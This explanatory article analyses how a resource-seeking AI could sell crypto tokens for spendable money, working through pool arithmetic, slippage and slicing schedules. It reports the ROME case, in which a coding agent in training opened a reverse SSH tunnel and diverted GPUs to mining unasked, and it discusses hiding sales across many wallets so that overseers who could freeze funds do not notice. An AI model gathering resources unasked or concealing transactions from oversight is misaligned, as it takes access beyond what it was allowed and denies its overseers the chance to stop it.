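# Liquidation tactics open to a resource-seeking AI and their limits

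## Why tokens must be sold before they can be spent

Crypto tokens are digital units whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. On the large public networks, anyone can read this ledger. Bitcoin and ether are the best-known tokens, but there are many thousands of others, most of them obscure, and a new one costs little to create. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that earned or stole such tokens would hold something with a quoted price. But it could not count on getting that price for a large holding, because a large sale pushes the price down while the sale is still going on.

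An AI system would find it hard to avoid selling its tokens. To do more in the world, it would mainly need computing power, human labour and equipment, and the suppliers of these mostly want currency. Cloud companies bill in dollars or another national currency, and workers need money for rent. Suppliers who do accept crypto tend to ask for one of the few large tokens or for a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to a currency's and can usually freeze it. A supplier could accept an obscure token directly, but would then have to sell it and would want a discount for the trouble.

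A *resource-seeking AI* is a system that gathers money or other means to serve a goal, whether or not anyone told it to. A trading bot whose owner asked for profit is one, and so is a coding assistant that starts collecting funds unasked. Concern about systems that do this unasked rests largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals might all pursue money and computing power because these help with nearly any goal.

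How far this holds for real systems is an open question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a formal version of the argument, in which an agent in a virtual environment has more power when it can reach more states. Shutdown permanently leaves the agent with a single state, so most goals favour avoiding it. The paper objects that the argument then moves from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources without extended support. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct results. They measured how often it showed behaviour such as self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception and resistance to oversight. The rate was 25.0% before this stage, rose to 46.1% near step 200 and ended at 11.8%. Training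 for reward did not steadily increase such behaviour, though a model whose training stopped near step 200 would have shown much more of it than the finished one.

### The ROME mining case

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba documented one case directly involving cryptocurrency in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper on building a coding agent called ROME. Few people noticed the passage until the press picked it up in March 2026. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at any moment, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

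Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and others were traffic patterns that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which is running computations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one instance it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection that lets an outside computer get in past a firewall. The researchers also found that graphics processors reserved for training had been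 used for mining. No prompt included instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

This was a small step towards buying anything. The researchers mention no coins earned, no wallet, no sale and no purchase. Mining also turns computing power, which the agent already had, into coins. A system trying to gain computing power would have to do the reverse, starting by selling the coins.

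Accounts of the motive go well beyond the evidence. The researchers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning and explain little more. The Block took this to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing and financial capacity would help with its tasks, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals". Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* were more doubtful. One noted that the passage is in the paper's section on data preparation, so the model responsible may have been one of the larger ones whose worked examples were used to train ROME. Another quoted a follow-up statement, attributed to Alibaba, that a model on a security audit had only simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no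 effect outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports diverted processors and a tunnel to an external address.

The paper is the researchers' own account, so it deserves more weight than the second-hand quoted statement. But it supports only the claim that an agent misused processors during training. Whether the agent was after money, and so whether it was resource-seeking at all, is unknown. The team later wrote training examples containing hidden security traps, paired with solutions that avoid them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* also mentions tighter restrictions on the model.

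Other AI systems have held tokens, including the chatbot Truth Terminal and the trading bot Lobstar Wilde. The Block reported that Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away about $250,000 worth. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has analysed how rogue agents might pay for copies of themselves.

### Where tokens are sold

Tokens stay on the ledger under an address, and one holder can have many addresses. The holder's wallet is software or a device that stores the secret keys for authorising transfers.

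The most familiar place to sell is a centralized exchange, a company that holds its customers' funds and matches their trades. Most use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A seller in a hurry accepts the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on.

A decentralized exchange (DEX) is a trading venue run by programs on a blockchain, with no operator holding the customer's funds. Most use an automated market maker (AMM), a program that sets prices by formula from the reserves of two tokens in a shared pool, instead of a list of offers. In *SoK*, a survey of these exchanges, Xu, Paruch and colleagues (2021) describe the pool as the single counterparty to every trade, with reserves deposited by outside investors who earn a fee on each one. A trader can therefore deal without waiting for someone who wants the other side. The price in a pool changes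 only when someone trades. *Decentralized Finance* (2023) contrasts this with order books, where professional dealers revise their offers as news comes in. A pool's price therefore goes stale, and arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between venues, bring it back in line with other venues.

Some of these exchanges let an obscure token trade only against one designated token, such as ether. Its holder then has to sell it for ether and sell the ether for a stablecoin or dollars.

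Trades on a blockchain also do not execute the moment they arrive. Jia and Yu (2026) explain in *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* that trades wait for the next block, a batch of transactions, and that whoever assembles the block decides their order and usually sells priority for a fee. They put spot trading on decentralized exchanges, meaning purchases for immediate delivery, at about $233.5 billion for August 2026, but the holder of an obscure token can draw only on the reserves in that token's own pools. A pool's reserves can also shrink for reasons outside the seller's control. When Base, a blockchain that the company Coinbase operates, shortened its block interval from two seconds to a fifth of a second in July 2025, the depth of the ether–dollar pool that Jia and Yu studied fell by about 19%.

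Two kinds of intermediary help with larger orders. An aggregator searches many pools and splits one order among them to get the best total price. An over-the-counter (OTC) desk is a dealer or broker that arranges large trades privately at a negotiated price. The law requires regulated desks, like regulated centralized exchanges, to establish who their clients are and where the money came from. These checks are often called KYC ("know your customer").

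### Paper value, spot price, slippage and price impact

A small pool can show the four quantities that matter in a sale. *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* (2025) uses one with 100 ether and 10,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. In its example, a trader buys 10 ether and pays 11.11% more than the starting price. The same pool can also be used to illustrate a sale.

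The *spot price* is the price of the next very small trade. Here it is 10,000 / 100 = 100 USDC per ether. The *paper value* of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the current quoted price, so 10 ether have a paper value of 1,000 USDC.

Now the holder sells all 10 ether. This kind of pool keeps the product of its two reserves constant, at 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000. After the sale the pool contains 110 ether, so it must contain 1,000,000 / 110 = 9,090.91 USDC. The seller receives the difference, 909.09 USDC before fees, or an average of 90.91 USDC per ether. *Slippage* is the percentage by which the average price received falls short of the spot price just before the sale, here 9.09%. *Price impact* is the fall in the spot price that the seller's own trade causes. The new spot price is 9,090.91 / 110 = 82.64, a fall of 17.36%. Price impact exceeds slippage because the price falls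 gradually from 100 to 82.64 during the sale, so the average price received is higher than the final spot price.

Slippage depends on the size of the trade relative to the pool. With ten times the reserves on both sides, the same 10 ether would fetch 990.10 USDC, and slippage would drop to about 1%. Xu and colleagues note that every trade against a pool incurs some slippage and that small pools amplify it. Large holdings of obscure tokens are therefore hard to sell at their paper value, because the pools for those tokens are often tiny by comparison.

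Chainlink's *What Is Slippage in Crypto and How Does It Work?* describes how a large order on an order book uses up the offers at each price and moves on to a worse one, so the loss comes in steps. Suppose the standing offers to buy are for 100 tokens at $1.00, 100 at $0.98 and 200 at $0.95. Someone who sells 300 tokens at once receives $293 instead of the paper value of $300, a slippage of 2.3%. The best remaining offer is then $0.95, so the price impact is 5%.

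Trading interfaces use these words a little differently. Uniswap's *Price Impact vs Price Slippage*, a help page from the developer of a large decentralized exchange, defines price impact as above but reserves "price slippage" for the gap between the price a trader expected and the price the trader got. By that definition, the seller who was quoted 909.09 USDC and received 909.09 suffered no slippage, despite getting 9% less than the spot price. Uniswap (2025) explains the "slippage tolerance" setting as the largest price difference a trader will accept between submitting a trade and its execution; beyond it, the trade fails. This setting limits unexpected losses but does not reduce the loss that the size of the order makes inevitable.

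Paper value misleads most when the holding is large and the market is thin. When WLFI, the token of the Trump family's venture World Liberty Financial, opened for general trading in 2025, news outlets put the family's gain at $4 billion to $6 billion. Molly White, in *Issue 92* of her newsletter *Citation Needed*, objected that the family could not yet sell its tokens, and that large sales in such a market would make the price collapse. She added that other investors would probably panic on seeing insiders sell. The pool formula calculates the price drop from the size of the sale alone, so it leaves out any further selling by people who draw conclusions from that sale.

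### Four tactics and three questions

Large sellers have four main ways of trying to limit the loss. They can sell in slices over time, so that buyers return and the price recovers between sales. They can split the order across several exchanges, or have an aggregator split it, so that no single pool or order book absorbs all of it. They can sell privately to an OTC desk, which takes the whole amount at an agreed price. Or they can pass the holding through many wallets, so that onlookers see many small sellers instead of one large one.

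Each tactic can be judged by how much slippage it avoids, who has to agree to the trade, and who can see it. Slippage can be calculated from market data. Agreement and visibility matter because even a seller who gets a good price can end up with nothing to spend if someone with the power to stop the sale notices it in time.

For example, the World Liberty team blocked the wallet of Justin Sun, the largest known investor in its WLFI token, within days of the token's launch. Sun held about 3 billion tokens, of which 595 million were free to trade. After he moved some 55 million of them, worth roughly $9 million on paper, the team blocked his wallet using a function in the token's own program. Sun said he had only been testing deposits and had sold nothing. White thinks the team may have feared for the price, which had already fallen from $0.28 to below $0.17, though World Liberty did not address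 Sun's case directly. More than a week later, it had still not unblocked the wallet.

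## What a single large sale costs

Selling an entire holding in one trade with one pool is the simplest way to turn it into money, but usually also the most expensive. All four tactics are meant to reduce this cost, so the single sale is the baseline for judging them.

### The constant-product rule

The earlier sale of 10 ether followed the constant-product rule, and the same rule gives a formula for a sale of any size. Let *x* be the pool's reserve of tokens and *y* its reserve of dollars, so that the spot price is *y*/*x*. If a seller adds *d* tokens and receives *r* dollars, then, leaving fees aside,

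(*x* + *d*) × (*y* − *r*) = *x* × *y*

Solving for *r* gives the proceeds of the sale:

*r* = *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*)

The seller thus receives the fraction *d*/(*x* + *d*) of the pool's dollars. That fraction gets closer to one as the sale grows but never reaches it, so a sale of any size brings in less than the pool holds.

Slippage equals the fraction of the pool's dollars that the seller takes. The average price per token is *r*/*d*, or *y*/(*x* + *d*), which is lower than the spot price by the fraction *d*/(*x* + *d*). A seller who takes a tenth of the pool's dollars therefore has 10% slippage, and one who takes nine tenths has 90%.

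If the average price is 1% below the old spot price (the slippage), the new spot price is 1.99% below it (the price impact). *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact* (Baude, Challet and Muni Toke, 2026) derives that price impact is about twice slippage when the trade is small compared with the pool. The ratio shrinks for larger trades, since neither figure can exceed 100%.

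They also use a shortcut in which slippage is *d*/*x* and price impact is twice that. It works well for a trade of 1% of the reserve, but for a trade of half the reserve it wrongly puts slippage at 50% and the new price at zero.

Percentages from different papers are not always comparable, even for identical trades. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) defines slippage as exactly *d*/*x*, because it counts the extra tokens a trader hands over for each dollar instead of the dollars missing for each token. The size of a price move also depends on which token's price is measured. In an example from *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026), a trader adds 10% to one reserve, which raises the price of the token the trader is buying by 21% and lowers the price of the token the trader is selling by 17.4%.

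### A seller with 500,000 tokens

Suppose a pool contains 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so the spot price is $1. A seller has 500,000 tokens, worth $500,000 on paper. Selling them all at once brings

1,000,000 × 500,000 / 1,500,000 = $333,333

or about 67 cents per token. Slippage is 33.3%. The pool is left with 1,500,000 tokens and $666,667, which makes the new spot price $0.444, a price impact of 55.6%. The first 100,000 tokens bring $90,909 and the last 100,000 only $47,619.

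Sales of other sizes into the same pool would turn out as follows.

| Tokens sold | Paper value | Proceeds | Slippage | New spot price | Price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $9,901 | 1.0% | $0.980 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,909 | 9.1% | $0.826 | 17.4% |
| 500,000 | $500,000 | $333,333 | 33.3% | $0.444 | 55.6% |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 50.0% | $0.250 | 75.0% |
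| 10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $909,091 | 90.9% | $0.008 | 99.2% |

As long as the sale is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the loss in dollars. Selling 10,000 tokens costs the seller $99 of paper value, and selling 20,000 costs $392. Splitting a sale in two reduces the loss only if the price recovers in between. If the seller sells 250,000 tokens for $200,000 and then another 250,000 before anyone else has traded, the second batch brings $133,333, and the total is $333,333, the same as from a single sale of 500,000.

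The missing $166,667 goes to whoever trades next. If the token still trades at $1 on other venues, an arbitrageur can bring the pool's price back to $1 by buying 500,000 tokens for $333,333, exactly what the seller received. Those tokens are worth $500,000 elsewhere. If there are no other venues, as is common for an obscure token, nobody has this reason to buy, and the price may stay low.

### Concentrated liquidity and order books

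A constant-product pool buys at every price down to zero, so most of its dollars are reserved for prices far below the current one. In the example, only $100,000 of the $1,000,000 is available between $1 and $0.81, and half becomes available only after the price drops below $0.25. *SILS* (2025) points out that such capital sits idle and earns no fees for the liquidity providers, the investors who deposit the reserves.

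Uniswap v3, the 2021 version of the exchange, lets each provider offer money only within a chosen price range, an arrangement called concentrated liquidity. *Fee Implied Volatility on Uniswap v3* (2026) explains that while the price stays inside the range, the deposit works like a constant-product pool with larger "virtual" reserves.

If the providers put the same 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000 into a range from $0.81 to about $1.23, the pool behaves within that range as if it held 10,000,000 tokens and $10,000,000. Selling 500,000 tokens then brings in $476,190 instead of $333,333, and slippage drops from 33.3% to 4.8%.

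But once the seller has sold about 1,111,000 tokens, the price reaches $0.81, the bottom of the range, and the providers' dollars are gone. A seller with more tokens can sell the rest only if someone has placed money at lower prices.

Concentration also lets providers commit much less capital. With 100,000 tokens and $100,000 in the same range, they can match the original pool's depth near $1. A seller of 10,000 tokens receives $9,901 from either pool, so a small trial sale would not reveal the difference between them. A seller with 500,000 tokens receives $100,000 from the concentrated pool for the first 111,111 and cannot sell the other 388,889 there.

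Actual pools usually combine many overlapping ranges, so the depth at any price is the sum of the deposits whose ranges include that price. *Dynamics of the Liquidity Profile in Concentrated Liquidity Provision* (2026) describes this depth as peaking around the current price most of the time. A large seller therefore usually starts where the pool is deepest and soon pushes the price into thinner parts. An estimate based on the depth at the current price would then be too low, because slippage increases as the pool thins.

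This makes a concentrated pool resemble an order book. *Dynamics of Liquidity Surfaces in Uniswap v3* (2025) compares the ranges to standing offers, though a range provides liquidity continuously across an interval, while an order book has fixed quantities at separate prices. Suppose buyers on an order book offer to buy 200,000 tokens at $0.99, 200,000 at $0.95 and 50,000 at $0.80. The seller in the example would receive $428,000 for 450,000 tokens, a much better average price than in the constant-product pool, and would have 50,000 tokens left over.

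Pools do make planning easier. Baude and colleagues note that the cost of a trade follows directly from a pool's pricing rule, whereas estimating it on an order book requires a model of how the market reacts. A seller can read a pool's reserves from the blockchain and calculate the proceeds to the dollar, provided nobody trades or withdraws first.

### When liquidity providers withdraw

Liquidity providers can generally withdraw their money at any time. *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* notes that the combined deposits in a constant-product pool follow the same rule as a single deposit. A withdrawal therefore just makes the pool smaller. If providers withdraw half the money in the example before the sale, the 500,000 tokens sell for $250,000 instead of $333,333. If they withdraw nine tenths, the tokens sell for $83,333, and slippage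 rises to 83.3%. The spot price is $1 in each case until the sale begins, so a seller who watches only the price would not notice the withdrawal.

Providers have a good reason to withdraw when they expect a large sale, because they are the ones buying. Before the sale, their reserves are worth $2,000,000. Afterward they have 1,500,000 tokens and $666,667, together worth $1,333,333 at the new price. If they had withdrawn beforehand and kept their tokens and dollars, their holdings would be worth $1,444,444. Staying in the pool costs them about $111,000, less the fees they earn, if the price does not recover. In a concentrated pool they can end up worse off, because if the price falls below their range, they hold only the falling token.

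It is less clear how often providers withdraw. Baude and colleagues assume in their model that providers leave their positions unchanged during a sale. They cite Cartea and others, who found that providers were much less active than traders and that a pool's liquidity stayed stable for about as long as a large order takes. But *Dynamics of the Liquidity Profile in Concentrated Liquidity Provision* describes depth that shifts as providers adjust their ranges in volatile markets.

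These two accounts are compatible if the market stays calm during the sale. That assumption seems reasonable for a heavily traded pair but is harder to defend for an obscure token, where a few people may have supplied nearly all the money. They can see on the public ledger that one address holds a large share of the tokens, and if that address starts to move them, each can withdraw in a single transaction. Offers on an order book are at least as fragile, because the buyers can cancel them.

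### The Lobstar Wilde case

In February 2026 an AI agent gave away a large holding by mistake, and the recipient sold it almost at once. The case is a rare chance to compare the arithmetic with a real sale, although the seller was a person, not the agent.

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, created the agent, Lobstar Wilde. He gave it an X account, a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the main token of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of turning this into $1 million. Strangers then launched a memecoin, a token based on little more than a joke, called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. On 22 February, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, by ChainCatcher's count.

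Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, gives the transfer's paper value as $441,788. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. On these figures, he received about 9% of the paper value, a slippage of about 91%.

#### Checking the arithmetic

The news reports do not give the pool's reserves, but the formula allows an estimate of them. If the recipient sold everything in one trade to one constant-product pool, a slippage of 91% means he took 91% of its dollars. The pool would then have contained about $44,000 and 5.2 million tokens, a tenth of the number he sold. The whole supply of LOBSTAR had a market value of more than $8 million at the time, but on this estimate no single sale could have brought in more than $44,000.

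The formula fits the price after the sale less well. HodlFM (2026) posted that LOBSTAR's total market value crashed to around $600,000 and then quickly rebounded, but by the formula it should have dropped to about $70,000. New buyers may have already pushed the price back up when someone recorded the $600,000, or the recipient may have sold only some of the tokens. A single constant-product sale that cut the market value from $8.4 million to $600,000 and brought in $40,000 would have involved only about 18 million tokens, a third of what he had.

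Most reports contradict a partial sale. SolanaFloor and HodlFM write that the recipient sold the full amount, as does Oramas (2026) in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*. Godbole writes the same but adds "supposedly". Only Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, allows for a partial sale, writing that the recipient was able to sell only about $40,000. The outlets may well have drawn on one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Still, three of them refer to blockchain records, while the $600,000 figure comes from a post that does not give the time of the reading. A full sale followed by a quick rebound is the more likely explanation.

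Blockworks' *Ross Ulbricht donation wallet enjoys perfect PvE moment* describes an earlier case with a similar mismatch. Someone had given half the supply of a memecoin to a wallet that collected donations for Ulbricht, the founder of the Silk Road marketplace. Whoever controlled the wallet tried to sell $12 million worth but set up the wrong type of pool and mispriced the tokens. An automated trader intercepted the tokens and sold them through an existing pool for $600,000, and the wallet received nothing. The price fell by 90%, whereas in a single constant-product pool, a sale that brought in only 5% of the paper value, as this one did, would have pushed the price down by more than 99%.

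In both cases, the price after the sale was higher than the formula implies. This could be because people bought soon after the crash, or because the reported paper value was too high.

#### Disagreements over the amounts

Sources disagree on the paper value of the LOBSTAR transfer. Sikder, Oramas and ForkLog (2026) put it at about $250,000, and the agent wrote on X that it had given away "a quarter million dollars". ForkLog values the tokens at $440,000 only later, after the price had risen. Godbole's figures support the higher value at the time of the transfer. He reports a price of $0.01099 the next morning, after a 32% rise in 24 hours, so the holding was worth about $437,000 a day earlier. But HodlFM reports that the price rose from $0.0038, at which the holding was worth about $200,000.

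The recipient would have emptied most of the pool under either of the disputed paper values. At $250,000, slippage would be 84% instead of 91%, and the estimate of the pool's dollars would rise from $44,000 to $48,000.

Two reports of the proceeds are outliers. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, gives about $50,000, but a note under the article says that ChatGPT refined it. The figure may come from confusion with the recipient's earlier balance, since HodlFM mentions that his address reportedly held around $50,000 before the transfer. MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) gives only about $6,000 because it counts what the recipient netted after a later loss. By its account, he put much of the money into a new token bearing his own name, which collapsed within minutes.

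#### The cause of the transfer

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gave his own explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. He started a new session, in which the agent learned from old transcripts that it used to buy small amounts of LOBSTAR and give them to people who begged. It did not learn that it already owned 5% of the supply. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

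An X user called Branch proposed instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, and misplaced the decimal point by three digits. This would explain the size of the error, but the agent sent its entire balance, which would have to have been a thousand times the intended gift by coincidence. Pash's explanation doesn't require that coincidence, and he had access to the agent's records. However, he is also responsible for the agent, and nobody seems to have checked his account independently. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request, but it is an AI-generated summary of news articles and adds no new evidence.

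Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. HodlFM found no public confirmation of this, though the token certainly profited from the attention.

#### The price afterwards

Pash writes that LOBSTAR's market value was back above its earlier level within an hour. SolanaFloor reports that it peaked at roughly $13 million within 24 hours, on a trading volume of about $42 million, and that the 52 million tokens were later worth almost $550,000. But some months later, MEXC quoted the token at about $0.0013, nearly 90% below its February high.

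The $550,000 is again a paper value, so it would be wrong to conclude that the recipient gave up half a million dollars by selling too soon. If the pool's liquidity had stayed the same, selling all the tokens at the higher price would have brought about $45,000, only $5,000 more than he got. He might have done better if providers had added money during the excitement, or if he had sold gradually to the people rushing in. But publicity around the agent's mistake attracted those buyers, and an ordinary seller could not count on them.

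If the agent had kept the tokens and sold them all at once, it would have sold into the same pool as the recipient and received about $40,000. By that measure, the agent lost far less than the $450,000 Pash estimated. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) repeats his estimate.

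## Selling in slices over time

A seller can reduce the loss by selling the holding in slices and leaving time between them for the price to recover. The usual method is a time-weighted average price (TWAP) order, which sells equal slices at regular intervals. The seller gets roughly the average price over the period.

### How a TWAP order works

CoW Swap, an interface for trading on decentralized exchanges, offers TWAP orders as a standard feature. CoW Protocol's *TWAP orders* explains that the user chooses the tokens, the total amount, the number of parts and the total duration, and the software calculates each part's size and the interval between parts. In its example, someone buys $1 million of ether over three hours in six parts, so an order for about $166,000 goes out every thirty minutes. A sale works the same way.

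Each part is a limit order, which executes only at a stated price or a better one. The user sets this price as a percentage called "price protection". With 10% protection, if the price is more than 10% worse than when the user placed the order, a part does not execute until the price recovers, according to CoW Protocol. The user signs the whole order at the start and cannot change it afterwards, only cancel it and place a new one.

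Each part costs money to execute on the blockchain, so parts have a minimum size. CoW Protocol's documentation lists a minimum of $5,000 per part on Ethereum in one place and $1,000 per order in another. The minimum is $5 on some cheaper networks.

CoW Protocol argues that slicing helps because the market can recover between the parts. The seller's gain depends almost entirely on that recovery.

### Ten slices of 50,000 tokens

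In the running example, the seller has 500,000 tokens and the pool contains 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000. Selling everything at once brings $333,333. Suppose the seller instead sells ten slices of 50,000.

If nobody else trades between slices, the first slice brings $47,619, the last brings $22,989, and all ten bring the same $333,333 as the two batches of 250,000. If buyers return the price to $1 before every slice, each brings $47,619, for a total of $476,190.

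The proceeds under partial recovery depend on whether buyers reverse half of the price's total fall from $1 or only half of the latest slice's fall. The two rules give the same result after the first slice, which lowers the price from $1 to $0.907. Buyers make up half of this fall, so the second slice starts at $0.954 and lowers the price to $0.867. If they then make up half of the whole distance to $1, the third slice starts at $0.933. Under this rule the starting price levels off at about $0.92, and the ten slices bring in about $445,000. If buyers instead reverse only half of the second slice's own fall, the third slice starts at $0.910. Half of every fall is then permanent, so the last slice starts at $0.675 and the total is about $394,000.

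| Recovery between slices | Money from new buyers | Seller's proceeds | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $333,333 | 33.3% |
| Half of each slice's own fall | $183,000 | $394,000 | 21.3% |
| Half of the whole distance to $1 | $359,000 | $445,000 | 11.0% |
| Full | $428,571 | $476,190 | 4.8% |

The second column shows how much other people pay into the pool between the first slice and the last. On these figures, the seller gains one dollar over the single sale for roughly every three dollars of new buying. Slicing therefore helps only to the extent that new buyers arrive. Waiting gives them time to do so, and the lower price may tempt some of them, but a token that few people want will not attract many buyers however long the seller waits.

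If the token also trades at $1 on other venues, arbitrageurs will buy it and resell it there. The price on those venues then falls too, unless they have enough buyers of their own.

Splitting the sale into more slices increases the total proceeds by less and less. If the price recovers fully between sales, two slices bring in $400,000, ten bring in $476,190 and a hundred bring in $497,512. Each additional slice also requires another round of buyers and costs another network fee.

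Price protection cannot make up for a lack of buyers, because it avoids a bad price by leaving the tokens unsold. With 10% protection and no price recovery between slices, only the first slice would sell, because the second would average $0.866 per token. If buyers bring the price halfway back to $1 after each slice, the second slice averages $0.909 and sells, but the third would average $0.890 and has to wait for more buyers.

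### Impact cost and price risk

While the seller waits, the price of the unsold tokens can move for reasons unrelated to the sale. Traders measure these movements by volatility, the standard deviation of the price change over a period such as a day.

Suppose the token's daily volatility is 4% and the seller sells one slice a day. After the first slice, 450,000 tokens are exposed to the next day's price movement, then 400,000 the day after, and so on. The standard deviation of the total proceeds is then about $34,000. At 20% daily volatility, it would be about $169,000, which is more than the maximum gain from selling in ten slices, $142,857. Daily volatility of 20% is not extreme for a memecoin. LOBSTAR, for example, rose 32% in the day after the agent's mistake. Selling one slice an hour at 4% daily volatility would reduce the standard deviation to about $7,000, but buyers would have only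 an hour to arrive between slices instead of a day.

Almgren and Chriss formalised this trade-off in papers published in 1999 and 2001, which Baude and colleagues credit with pioneering the modelling of large sales. In their framework, the seller chooses the schedule that minimises

E[*C*] + λ × Var[*C*]

Here *C* is the cost of the sale, the paper value minus the proceeds. E[*C*] is its average, Var[*C*] is its variance, and λ measures how strongly the seller dislikes risk. Selling fast raises the average cost because larger trades move the price more, while selling slowly raises the variance.

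The model has two kinds of price impact, both proportional to the size of the trade. Instantaneous impact affects only the slice that causes it, as in the last row of the table. Permanent impact never goes away, as in the first row. When trades are small and frequent, permanent impact costs the same in total whatever the schedule, so only instantaneous impact and price risk determine the best one:

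*u*(*t*) = *X* × sinh(κ(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(κ*T*), where κ = √(λσ²/η)

*X* is the number of tokens at the start, *u*(*t*) is the number still unsold at time *t*, and *T* is the deadline. σ is the volatility, and η measures the cost of instantaneous impact. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is nearly linear for small values and grows exponentially for large ones.

For a seller who does not mind risk, λ is zero and the formula reduces to a straight line, so selling at a constant rate (TWAP) is the best schedule under this model's assumptions. A seller who dislikes risk, or who holds a more volatile token, should sell more at the beginning. If κ*T* is 2, for example, the seller should have sold about 68% of the tokens by the halfway point instead of 50%.

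A TWAP order adds price risk compared with selling at once, because the seller knows the current price but not the average price over, say, the next three hours. CoW Protocol lists smoothing out volatility among the benefits of TWAP orders. The average does vary less than the price at the end of the three hours, so a TWAP order reduces risk compared with waiting to sell everything then.

### Gradual recovery and the best schedule

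In the Almgren–Chriss model, a price fall disappears before the next slice or stays forever. Obizhaeva and Wang developed a model of what lies in between, called transient impact, in which the price recovers gradually. In its simplest form, the recovery is exponential:

impact before the next slice = *e*^(−ρΔ) × (impact before the last slice + impact of the last slice)

Δ is the time between slices and ρ is the speed of recovery. When ρΔ is about 0.69, half the accumulated impact disappears between slices, which is the rule that gave $445,000.

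The best schedule under this rule has a large trade at each end and smaller, equal ones in between. The large first trade starts the recovery early, leaving plenty of time to profit from it. With the middle trades, the seller sells only about as fast as the price recovers. The last trade can be large because its impact doesn't lower the price of any later slice.

In the running example, the bucket schedule sells 83,333 tokens in each of the first and last slices and 41,667 in each of the eight between. It brings in about $446,300, only $1,500 more than equal slices. The schedule matters far less here than how quickly buyers return, which the seller does not control.

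Traders do seem to use such schedules. In *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, Barone and Lillo (2026) reconstructed 4.3 million metaorders, large orders that traders split into many smaller trades, on Hyperliquid, a blockchain with a built-in order book. On average, these traders traded at 1.5 to 1.7 times the constant rate in the first tenth of the execution time, slowed to 0.6 to 0.8 times that rate in the middle, and sped up to 1.1 to 1.4 times in the last tenth.

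#### Schedules for Uniswap pools

Baude and colleagues apply transient impact to a constant-product pool of the Uniswap v2 type. They also find a bucket, but its first trade is larger than its last, and the trades in between shrink slightly. This happens because the expected impact of later trades in the pool increases with volatility, so it pays to sell somewhat earlier. In models of order books, such lopsidedness usually comes from a seller's dislike of risk, but the seller in this model cares only about average proceeds.

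The shape of the schedule depends on how the price recovers. If it recovers quickly at first and then ever more slowly, the schedule is U-shaped, with trades growing gradually towards both ends. If recovery speeds up, the middle trades grow and the first and last shrink. If almost all of the price impact is permanent, most of the selling moves to the start. If all of it is permanent, as a seller who expects no more buyers should assume, the seller should sell everything at once.

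A seller who expects the price to stay level on average should divide their holdings in the same proportions whether a Uniswap v2 pool is deep or shallow, although they lose more in a shallow one. Uniswap's 0.3% fee lowers the proceeds but hardly changes the schedule.

In Uniswap v3, depth varies with the price. The model assumes a deep zone above a threshold price and half that depth below it. When the threshold is far below the current price, the v2 schedule still applies. When it is closer, the seller should sell earlier, before a chance fall in the price makes selling more expensive. If the price is exactly at the threshold and stays there, the seller should wait and sell everything at the deadline, in the hope that the price rises into the deep zone before then.

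These results come from simulated data, and Baude and colleagues leave measuring actual recovery speeds to a companion paper. Their order is also only 0.1% of the pool's token reserve. The running example's 500,000 tokens are half the reserve, so the approximations behind their formulas would not hold. For a holder of that size, the model is more reliable for deciding which way to change the schedule than by how much.

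### The square-root law

On an order book, there is no formula that fixes the price impact in advance. But researchers have found a regularity in how large, divided orders move prices, known as the square-root law:

impact ≈ *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

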